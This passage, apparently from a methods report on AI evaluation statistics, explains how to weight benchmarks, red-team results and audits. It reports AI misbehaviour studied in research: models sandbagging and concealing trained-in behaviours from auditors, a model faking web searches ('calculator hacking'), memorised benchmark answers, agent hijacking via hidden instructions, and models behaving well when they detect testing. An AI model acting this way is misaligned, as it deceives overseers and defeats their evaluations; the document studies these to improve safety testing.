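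### Hierarchical models

The UK's AI Security Institute has developed software for data with several levels, such as runs within items and items within subject areas. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, describe its hierarchical Bayesian models, which estimate the variation at each level together. In a simple version with several subject areas, or domains, the model is

correct answers in domain j ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ)

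log(pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ)) = dⱼ

dⱼ ~ Normal(μ, σ²)

The first line describes the sampling noise from having only nⱼ items. The second puts the success rate pⱼ on a log-odds scale, and the third lets the domains vary around an average, μ. The variance σ² has the same role as τ² in the magnesium trials. Estimates for domains with few items also use data from the other domains, so they move toward the average.

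Luettgau and colleagues applied the model to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 47% on 1,257 coding items and 84% on 6,768 reasoning items. Pooling all the items would give 78%, with a standard error of about half a percentage point. This is closer to the reasoning score only because the reasoning benchmarks had more items. The hierarchical estimate was halfway between the two domain scores, with an interval wide enough to cover both. But with only two domains, the width of that interval depends heavily on the prior, which is the analyst's assumption about σ before seeing the data.

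These models are especially useful for tests of AI agents, where runs are expensive and data are scarce. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares them with the cluster bootstrap, which recalculates a score many times from randomly chosen groups of items. The hierarchical models' estimates of how much extra reasoning helped an agent were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap's.

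The third line of the model assumes that the domains vary independently around μ. If every benchmark has the same flaw, the flaw's effect becomes part of μ, and the model treats it as the AI system's real performance.

### Merging many benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI merges benchmarks of coding, mathematics and other skills into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method. Each AI model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a:

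expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer estimates all of these values together, so the models don't all need to have taken the same tests. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

This method removes the bias of a benchmark that is too strict with every model, because the benchmark's estimated difficulty rises and the comparison between models stays about the same. But an error that favours the same models on many benchmarks raises their estimated ability. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95, across 118 model versions, between the Epoch index and another index built from different benchmarks. This suggests that neither index contains much random noise. It doesn't rule out shared errors,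 because the indices would also agree if the same models had trained on leaked items from both sets of benchmarks.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied over 4,000 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. In the statistical model they preferred, the chance of a correct answer rises with

a₀g + a₁s − b

where g is the AI model's general ability, s is an extra ability specific to that benchmark, and b is the item's difficulty. The weights a₀ and a₁ show how much the item depends on each ability.

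The benchmarks had too many items to fit at once, so Hardy and colleagues drew a random subset from each benchmark, fitted the model, repeated this many times and combined the results, giving more weight to estimates with smaller errors. Inverse-variance weighting suits this step because each repeat draws its items separately from the same pool. The sampling errors are therefore independent once the pool is fixed, a property called conditional independence. This property applies only to sampling error. A wrong answer key in the pool can affect every repeat, and averaging the repeats does not remove that error.

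Different benchmarks have no such guarantee, because nobody draws them at random from a known pool. Developers may take items from the same websites, copy one another's formats and use the same AI model as a grader. Hardy and colleagues found signs of this dependence. After they allowed for general and benchmark-specific abilities, some pairs of items were still correlated, and the strongest remaining correlations were between items from different benchmarks. When they shuffled the items randomly among the benchmarks, the more flexible statistical models still fitted well. An item's benchmark is therefore a poor guide to which errors it shares with other items.

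The choice of ranking method matters most at the top of the leaderboard. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by general ability, about 90% of those in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% kept its place in that group.

### Errors that benchmarks share

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a real software problem and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI released it in 2024 and used it to track capabilities under its safety policy. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores. The leading score had reached 80.9%, with a sampling standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points, but the benchmark's flaws caused much larger errors.

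The first was faulty answer keys. Software engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Most of these had tests that rejected correct solutions or checked for features that the task description never mentioned. Even if the 362 unreviewed tasks are all sound, the faulty ones make up about 16% of the benchmark.

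Models had also seen some of the answers. When OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, all three could recall details of some tasks or their solutions. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much this raised their scores, but GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks, 6% of the benchmark, that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description did not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. A model that has seen the answers can therefore pass faulty tests that a better programmer would fail.

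All 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 public Python repositories, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, which now labels it "Flawed". A model trained heavily on those repositories has an advantage on every task, and on any other benchmark that draws on the same repositories.

OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws that advice. The paper's audit estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken. Like the older benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro takes its tasks from the histories of software projects, and it has similar faults, including overly strict tests. Averaging the two scores would not cancel these faults.

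Leading models reached a pass rate of 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, which leaves 144 failed tasks. OpenAI counted 200 broken tasks in the more conservative of its two reviews, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 of them. It could have guessed what the tests required, remembered the solutions, or benefited from tests that were too lenient.

AI graders may be another shared source of error. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and, for benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, examined what made two benchmarks rank the models similarly. The coefficient was 0.53 for both using an AI grader and about zero for both measuring the same concept. Dividing the scoring methods into three types instead of two narrowed the gap to 0.28 against 0.14. These results don't prove that the graders' mistakes caused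 the similarity, because tests with AI graders also ask for free-form answers, which may require different skills from multiple choice.

### How well safety benchmarks agree

Of the 56 benchmarks, 39 covered safety. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked models very differently. Within refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations were close to zero or negative. Benchmarks on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another.

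BBQ, a popular test of bias, shows how this can happen. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may reason badly. Across the 53 models, BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

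Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found similar disagreement among tests of AI agents. Across the 18 models that completed three such benchmarks, the median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. It also had the worst score on R-Judge's measure of how often a model correctly judges harmless records to be harmless. AgentHarm's score doesn't distinguish refusing a task from failing at it, so a weak model can look safe.

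The link with capability also depended on how Wang and colleagues scored the answers. On R-Judge, accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, but the correlation was 0.16 for the safe records alone.

These figures are correlations between scores across models, whereas minimum-variance weights require correlations between errors. If two equally good benchmarks measured the same quantity with independent errors, the correlation between their scores would be

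V_true / (V_true + V_error)

where V_true is the variance of the real differences between models. A correlation of 0.22 would then mean that the error variance is about 3.5 times V_true. If the benchmarks also share errors, part of the 0.22 comes from those errors, and the real ratio is even worse. Wang and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that the benchmarks target different behaviours and should not be expected to agree. In that case there is no single target quantity for an average to estimate.

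Estimating these correlations takes many models. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm and the R-Judge measure across seven models, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. A quarter of random sets of seven models gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value, so a covariance matrix based on so few models would be very unreliable.

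### Test rates and deployment rates

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* provides the deployment data needed to estimate a prediction variance for OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then counted the replies that showed each of 20 types of misbehaviour, such as harassment or lying about tool use. After release, the same grader counted such replies in real conversations with the new model.

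For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had improved the method after the model's release. They compared the forecasts with two simpler ones. One reused the previous model's rates. The other used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a conventional benchmark of prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. To convert the benchmark's scores into deployment rates, they fitted a line for each type of misbehaviour to data from three earlier models.

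The simulation was good at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Over three releases, rates that Challenging Prompts also covered changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in 7.

Predicting the rates themselves was harder. The next table shows typical error factors, newly calculated from the published GPT-5.4 rates. Each factor is the root mean square of the logarithm of the ratio of forecast to real rate, converted back to a ratio. A factor of 2 means that forecasts were typically half or double the real rate.

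| Forecast | Typical error factor, all 20 types | Typical error factor, the 9 types that Challenging Prompts covers |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated deployment | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Previous model's rates | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Challenging Prompts | not available | about 5 |

Across all 20 types, the simulation did slightly worse than assuming no change, mainly because of one large error. In "calculator hacking", a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Without this type, the simulation's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.7, compared with 2.1 for the previous model's rates. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real product, and say they have since fixed the main suspected cause.

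These factors include sampling noise, which matters for the rarest types, so they are closer to a total variance than to a pure prediction variance. Like the variance for the footbridge's first mode, they also include bias, because the forecasts were about a third too low on average.

These figures don't account for grader mistakes. The same grader marked both sets of conversations, so if it missed half of all harassment, the forecast and the measured rate could match perfectly even though the true rate was twice as high.

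The target quantity also changes over time. For a typical type of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the product. The rates exclude business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

Outside evaluators can't use private ChatGPT conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error factor across models rose from 1.75 to 2.44. Outsiders could still make rough forecasts of this kind, at least for OpenAI's models.

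For the nine types in the last column, the average squared log error is about 0.28 for the simulation and 2.7 for Challenging Prompts, so weighting by inverse total variance would give the simulation roughly ten times as much weight. Almost all of that difference comes from two types, extremism and non-violent wrongdoing, for which GPT-5.4 had no failures on Challenging Prompts. For these two, the converted forecasts were 0.1 and 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies, while the real rates were 4.6 and 11.4. For the other seven types, forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.6 for Challenging Prompts and 1.4 for the simulation.

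## Red-team reports: why the cleanest result can get too much weight

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2 of the 520 prompts in a benchmark, and a red team succeeds in 40 of 200 attempts to draw out the same kind of harm. The failure rates are 0.38% and 20%. The usual formula, p(1 − p)/n, gives these variances:

benchmark: 0.00385 × 0.99615 / 520 ≈ 0.0000074

red team: 0.2 × 0.8 / 200 = 0.0008

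Inverse-variance weighting therefore gives the benchmark about 109 times as much weight as the red team. The combined rate is 0.56%, with a stated standard deviation of 0.27 percentage points. If the developer had promised that fewer than 1% of attacks would succeed, this average would seem to support the promise, even though one in five of the red team's attacks succeeded.

### Why low rates get high weights

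The benchmark has 2.6 times as many trials as the red-team exercise, which explains only a small part of the 109-fold difference in their weights. The remaining factor of about 42 comes from p(1 − p), which shrinks as the rate approaches zero, so a source that finds less harm gets more weight for the same number of trials.

Luck can have the same effect. In Lista's example of two identical experiments, the one that happened to record fewer events got four times the weight. Jackson and White (2018) point out in *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* that standard meta-analysis treats the variances as known, so it does not account for this link between estimates and their variances.

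If the benchmark finds no failures, its estimated variance is zero and its weight is infinite, so the combined rate is 0% whatever the red team found. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, criticise this variance formula because its error bars vanish when a model gets every question right or every one wrong. They also found that it understates uncertainty in less extreme cases. In their simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

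### Standard repairs

One fix is to smooth the rates. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that amounts to adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to each source. A run of 520 prompts with no failures then has an estimated failure rate of 1/522, or 0.19%, and a variance above zero.

A second repair is to average the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), instead of the rates. The variance of a source's log-odds is roughly

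1/failures + 1/successes

where a success is a harmless answer. Analysts often add half to each count so that a zero does not make the formula break down.

Jackson and White also describe methods that calculate every source's variance from an averaged rate, as Lista's correction does. A fourth option is to add a between-source variance, as in the magnesium trials. The table applies each method to the red team's 40 successes in 200 attempts and to two possible benchmark results.

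| Method | Benchmark's weight relative to red team's, 2 failures in 520 | Combined rate | Benchmark's weight relative to red team's, 0 failures in 520 | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual variances | 109 | 0.56% | infinite | 0% |
| Smoothed rates | 73 | 0.84% | 218 | 0.28% |
| Log-odds, with halves added | 0.08 | 16.0% | 0.02 | 18.8% |
| Variances from one averaged rate | 2.6 | 5.8% | 2.6 | 5.6% |
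| Added between-source variance | 1.04 | 10.0% | 1.04 | 9.8% |

Smoothing removes the infinite weight, but the clean benchmark still dominates. Its weight also depends on an arbitrary choice of how much to add. Adding half a failure and half a success, another common convention, raises the benchmark's relative weight from 218 to about 430.

The log-odds method has the opposite fault. Its variance depends mainly on the number of failures, so the source with more failures gets more weight. When the benchmark result improves from 2 failures to none, the combined harm rate rises from 16.0% to 18.8%, because the benchmark gets less weight.

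Correlation between trials also biases estimated log-odds. *Inference for binomial probability based on dependent Bernoulli random variables* (Bakbergenuly, Kulinskaya and Morgenthaler, 2016) shows that adding one half to the counts of successes and failures removes most of the bias when trials are independent, but that a larger sample does not remove the bias caused by correlation. By the paper's approximation, if the true rate is 10% and the correlation between trials is 0.05, the average log-odds in a large sample corresponds to a rate of about 8%.

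The rule of three avoids estimating a variance. A model with failure rate p passes all n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, an upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate. For 520 prompts with no failures, the limit is about 0.58%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this rule when reading reports of operations with no complications.

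But an upper limit is not an estimate, so it cannot go into a weighted average. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent, which radiologists inject before a scan. None of its first 167 patients had a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, but the older agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. Using a prior based on the older agent, they calculated an upper 95% limit of 0.11%. When no events have been observed, the result depends heavily on what the analyst believed beforehand.

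All these repairs also treat the zero as accurate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm as well as how many patients they studied.

### An average rate and success under search

The table's combined rates range from 0.56% to 16% for the same counts. The two original rates are almost seven standard deviations apart, so the methods differ mostly in how they average two different quantities: the failure rate over a fixed set of prompts and the success rate of an active search.

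Both results could be correct for the same model. If an answer to any prompt has a 0.38% chance of being harmful, an attacker who can try K times succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.0038)ᴷ

which reaches 20% after about 58 tries. The benchmark would then describe one try and the red team 58.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured a similar gap in tests of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Red teamers then developed new attacks for that model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back.

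In another test, CAISI repeated attacks on five tasks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt on every task had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have risen to almost 100%. It probably rose less because some tasks were much harder to hijack than others, so the formula for K tries would be a poor way to convert one rate into the other.

### When attack success rates are comparable

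*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate comparable quantities, and the tests must measure those quantities accurately. To meet the first condition, evaluators have to specify what counts as success, which harmful goals they are sampling and what resources the attacker has.

In one example, researchers compared two attack methods on the language model Llama 2 and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first method, they generated 392 answers to each request and used a scoring program to pick the one most likely to be harmful. For the second, they generated one answer to each request. A request with a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer on each try has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 tries, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

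Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the effect of repetition alone. They sent 160 requests to a small version of Llama 2, 50 times each, with high randomness and no special attack. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. The best specialised attack in an earlier comparison had reached 88%, although with a somewhat different judge.

The second condition often fails because of the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

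(true-positive rate) × α + (false-positive rate) × (1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models have the same true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models. For rare harms, false positives matter most. A judge that wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless answers would report about 2 failures in 520 prompts for a model that never fails.

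The requests may also be poor measures of harm. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities that were listed as harmful in a published test. They judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two would not, and the other seven were borderline.

One target quantity can sometimes be converted into another. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, distinguish the risk from the worst query, the share of queries whose risk exceeds a threshold, and the chance of at least one failure across all queries. They estimate each test query's probability of producing a harmful answer, even when it is tiny, and extrapolate from the ten highest values to a much larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten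 of the true risk. The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so it does not cover attackers who change their approach as they learn.

### Likelihood ratios instead of averages

Kaur's method avoids averaging by measuring how far a result shifts the odds that the model has an elevated failure rate, p₁, rather than an acceptable one, p₀. The result multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the rate is p₁ divided by its probability if the rate is p₀.

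For n independent prompts with no failures, the ratio is

Λ₀ = ((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))ⁿ

For exactly one failure, it is

Λ₁ = (p₁ / p₀) × ((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))ⁿ⁻¹

The table gives Kaur's results for 520 prompts when the acceptable rate is half the elevated rate. The factors in brackets show how much each result changes the odds.

| Elevated rate | Clean run | Exactly one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.78 bits for the acceptable rate (13.7) | 2.77 bits for the acceptable rate (6.8) |
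| 0.1% | 0.38 bits for the acceptable rate (1.3) | 0.63 bits for the elevated rate (1.5) |
| 0.01% | 0.04 bits for the acceptable rate (1.03) | 0.96 bits for the elevated rate (1.9) |

If the elevated failure rate is 0.1%, as in the earlier example, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean run. If it is 1%, the clean run is stronger evidence, and even a single failure favors the safer hypothesis. The elevated rate would then produce 5.2 failures on average and the acceptable rate 2.6, so one failure is fewer than either hypothesis predicts. The two results are equally strong evidence at an elevated rate of about 0.13%.

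The two failures in the opening example show how much the choice of hypotheses matters. They are about 3.4 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but about 3.1 times as likely at 0.1% as at 0.05%. Evaluators should therefore choose the two rates before they see the results.

Kaur uses Λ₀ to calculate how many prompts a useful clean run needs. If it should multiply the odds of elevated risk by a factor τ or less, the requirement is approximately

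n ≥ −ln τ / (p₁ − p₀)

To cut the odds to a tenth (τ = 0.1) when the acceptable rate is half the elevated one, evaluators need 458 prompts at an elevated rate of 1%, 4,602 at 0.1% and 46,049 at 0.01%. The right τ depends on the prior odds and on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds are even, τ is 0.01 and evaluators need twice as many prompts.

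Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that one result can shift the odds within a testing budget. With at most 100,000 prompts, a clean run can't halve the odds if the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms that rare, developers need another kind of evidence.

### Discrimination

Kaur applies the same reasoning to red teaming. Let q₁ be the probability that a red-team campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If the campaign fails, the strength of the evidence for safety, in bits, is

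κ = |log₂((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))|

Kaur calls κ the procedure's discrimination. A campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones provides 3.17 bits of evidence when it fails. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence if the elevated rate is 0.1%. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, its failure provides only 0.58 bits. If it succeeds equally often against both kinds of model, its failure provides no evidence.

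Successes work similarly. A success multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.9/0.1 = 9 in the first case, but by only 0.9/0.85, or about 1.06, in the second. A high attack success rate therefore does not by itself make a red-team exercise informative.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a public competition in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once, so the models could be told apart only by the number of successful attacks, which differed sharply.

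Evaluators can estimate q₁ by running the campaign on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report their red teams' success rates against them. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires models already known to be acceptable. Kaur's figures for q₁ and q₀ are illustrations, not measurements of real red teams.

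### Are the trials independent?

Kaur's formulas assume nearly independent trials, and benchmarks often break this assumption. The benchmark in the earlier example has 104 requests, each phrased in five ways, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group. If all 520 prompts were independent, a clean run would carry 3.78 bits at an elevated rate of 1%. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial distribution for correlated prompts. Modelling the groups this way reduces the evidence to about 1.7 bits, so the clean run changes the odds by a factor of 3.3 instead of 13.7.

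Red-team attempts are usually much less independent. An expert who makes 100 attempts and learns from each one has, in Kaur's terms, run one trial. A second trial would need a different person or a fresh start, with no information from the first. The 40 successes in 200 attempts might all exploit the same weakness.

Correcting for the correlation between attempts in the weighted average would make the original problem worse. Suppose four people made 50 attempts each, and the correlation between one person's attempts was 0.3. The variance of the red team's rate would be 15.7 times as large as if the attempts were independent. If the benchmark's prompts were independent, its relative weight would rise from 109 to about 1,700. The correction properly accounts for how little 200 attempts reveal about the average success rate, but it moves the combined rate even closer to the benchmark's rate,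 which measures something else.

One cause can also affect every trial, as when a model detects that it is being tested and behaves well throughout. Adding more prompts would not solve this problem.

### When to multiply likelihood ratios

Likelihood ratios from two sources can be multiplied if the sources are independent once the truth is fixed. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) explains that this independence must hold under both hypotheses. The sources may still agree often, because both respond to the truth, but they must not share errors. The ratios must also compare the same two hypotheses. A benchmark's ratio for failure rates of 1% and 0.5% cannot be multiplied by a red team's ratio for whether an attack is possible.

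*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) warns that sources often break the independence assumption, for example when several metrics use the same dataset or AI model. The general rule for two results, E₁ and E₂, is to calculate their joint ratio:

P(E₁ and E₂ | unsafe) / P(E₁ and E₂ | acceptable)

Suppose two red teams each succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, and both fail to break a new model. If their results are independent within each group, the odds that the new model is unsafe fall by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. If the teams use many of the same attacks, so that their results have a correlation of 0.5 within each group, both fail against 5.5% of unsafe models and 85.5% of acceptable ones. The odds then fall by a factor of only about 16.

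Joint evaluation can also make evidence stronger. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on legal proof, describes two independent witnesses who tell the same unusual story. Each account might look invented alone, but two liars would be unlikely to invent the same details. Similarly, when two red teams separately find the same unexpected weakness, their reports support each other more than two vague reports of success would.

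### What one reproduced failure can refute

Some safety claims are about what is possible rather than how often it happens. If a developer claims that nobody can get a model to give a certain kind of dangerous help, one genuine example refutes the claim. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teams often look for such an "existence proof" without trying to measure a rate.

The example still has to be genuine, because a judge might mistake invented or useless instructions for dangerous help. Kaur therefore considers failures that someone has reproduced. If ε is the probability that the procedure reports a reproduced failure when the model is incapable of it, the likelihood ratio is 1/ε. With ε = 1%, the report multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 100. A clean benchmark result has a ratio of about 1 for this question, because a model that fails only under rare conditions would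 probably pass too.

Estimating ε can bring back the problem of zero counts, since a careful laboratory may never have seen a false positive. Choosing a high value to be cautious would be a mistake here, because overstating ε understates the danger of a reproduced failure. Winkler and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a newborn was the first to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 negative results. The baby's estimated chance of having the disorder was 1.8% using the rule of three's upper limit for the false-positive rate, and 5.3% using the researchers' best estimate of that rate.

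A reproduced failure is weak evidence of how often the harm will occur in ordinary use, and a benchmark may still provide the best estimate of that. But more benchmark data can't restore the claim that the failure is impossible. In the opening example, ten times as many prompts with the same failure rate would lower the combined rate from 0.56% to 0.40%, but the red team's attacks would work as well as before. The developer would have to fix the weakness or withdraw the claim, and any fix would have to be followed by a new search for failures.

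## Audits by people and by AI: how independent are the reviewers?

A developer can show an auditor things that outside testers rarely see, such as a model's internal activity, its training data or unpublished test results. An auditor can also use different methods from the developer's, and usually has less to gain from a favourable result. An audit may therefore find mistakes that all of the developer's own tests share.

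Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, showed how much auditors' access to a model can matter. They gave a team of auditors five models. A rival team had trained two of them to hide some of their abilities during tests, which is called sandbagging. The auditors had 160 person-hours to study the models' answers and internal activity, and they missed one of the two. They found it in a second phase, when they could train the models themselves. Training on a single correct answer restored the model's full performance.

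### Giving an opinion a variance

Unlike a benchmark score, an audit opinion comes with no estimate of sampling variance. A single opinion doesn't show how much another auditor would have disagreed or how often such opinions are wrong.

A track record could provide the missing numbers. Suppose auditors had graded 20 systems "adequate", and the systems' harm rates later averaged 8 per 100,000 conversations, with a standard deviation of 6. A new "adequate" grade would then be an estimate of 8 with a variance of about 38, which is 36 for the spread between systems plus 36/20 for the uncertainty in the average. This would be a total variance because the spread includes both the auditors' inconsistency and the mismatch between grades and harm.

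A record like this would take years to build. Testing auditors on a mix of sound systems and systems with planted flaws is quicker, and it gives a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. Kaur's method uses these two rates to turn a red-team result into a likelihood ratio, and the same calculation works for an audit.

### Tests with planted flaws

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a secret preference for one country's interests. They also trained them not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied prompts, raised this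 to 58.0%.

The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool, for 896 runs per tool. If the runs were independent, the 35.5% figure would have a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points. But success depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which group a real flaw would resemble, so the prediction variance is much larger than the identification variance.

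Every model in that test had a hidden behaviour, so the test did not measure false alarms. False alarms were a serious problem for Taylor and colleagues' auditors, who at first judged all three honest models to be sandbagging. The rival team had given some models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Taylor and colleagues caution that one team of auditors and ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate a detection rate.

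*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates with more auditors, but on research records instead of models. A researcher carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly and then produced 12 sabotaged versions that reached wrong conclusions. Twenty-five people did 104 audits of these records. For each audit, they had 90 minutes and help from AI, and they could run experiments.

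The auditors put the chance of sabotage at 54% or more in 51% of audits of sabotaged records and 31% of audits of honest ones. If such a rating counts as a warning, a warning multiplies the odds of sabotage by 0.51/0.31, or about 1.6. A lower rating, or clean opinion, multiplies them by 0.49/0.69, or about 0.7, which is half a bit of evidence by Kaur's measure. Overall, the auditors' ratings did not distinguish sabotaged records from honest ones significantly better than chance.

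The auditors also had to explain what was wrong. They fully identified a flaw in 17% of the cases where they could have done so. For 16 of the 33 planted flaws, no auditor identified the problem even partly.

### Agreement between auditors

Agreement between auditors is easier to measure than accuracy, because it can be measured without knowing the right answer, but it does not reveal the errors that auditors share. In one of Shenoy and colleagues' sabotaged records, four of five auditors fully identified one major flaw and the fifth partly identified it, but all five missed the other two.

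The published scores allow a rough estimate of how often two auditors miss the same flaw. The table compares the average score for one audit with the score for two audits' combined findings. Partly identifying a flaw earns half credit.

| Auditor | One audit | Two audits, if misses were independent | Two audits, measured | Implied correlation between misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21.9% | 39% | 33.9% | 0.30 |
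| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.8% | 53% | 40.9% | 0.58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32.6% | 55% | 42.4% | 0.55 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 37.1% | 60% | 45.5% | 0.64 |

Individually, the AI auditors scored higher than the people, although the differences could be due to chance. A second audit by the same AI model fell further short of what an independent audit would have added than a second person's audit did. The correlations between auditors' misses are approximate because one researcher planted all 33 flaws. The people had also read the same AI-written audits of each record, which may have made their misses more alike.

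Repeating an AI audit can add nothing. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes a test in which an AI auditor examined medical prediction models with planted flaws. The auditor noticed in all three runs that one model reversed the effect of a patient's age, but missed in all three that another reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder. An audit script that used a different method found both flaws.

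### Correlated errors between language models

Using a different AI model for the second audit may help less than expected. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

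Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Models from the same company agreed more often, but the more accurate models made similar mistakes even when from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an agreement rate of 87% on a legal test. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best model alone got 90.5%.

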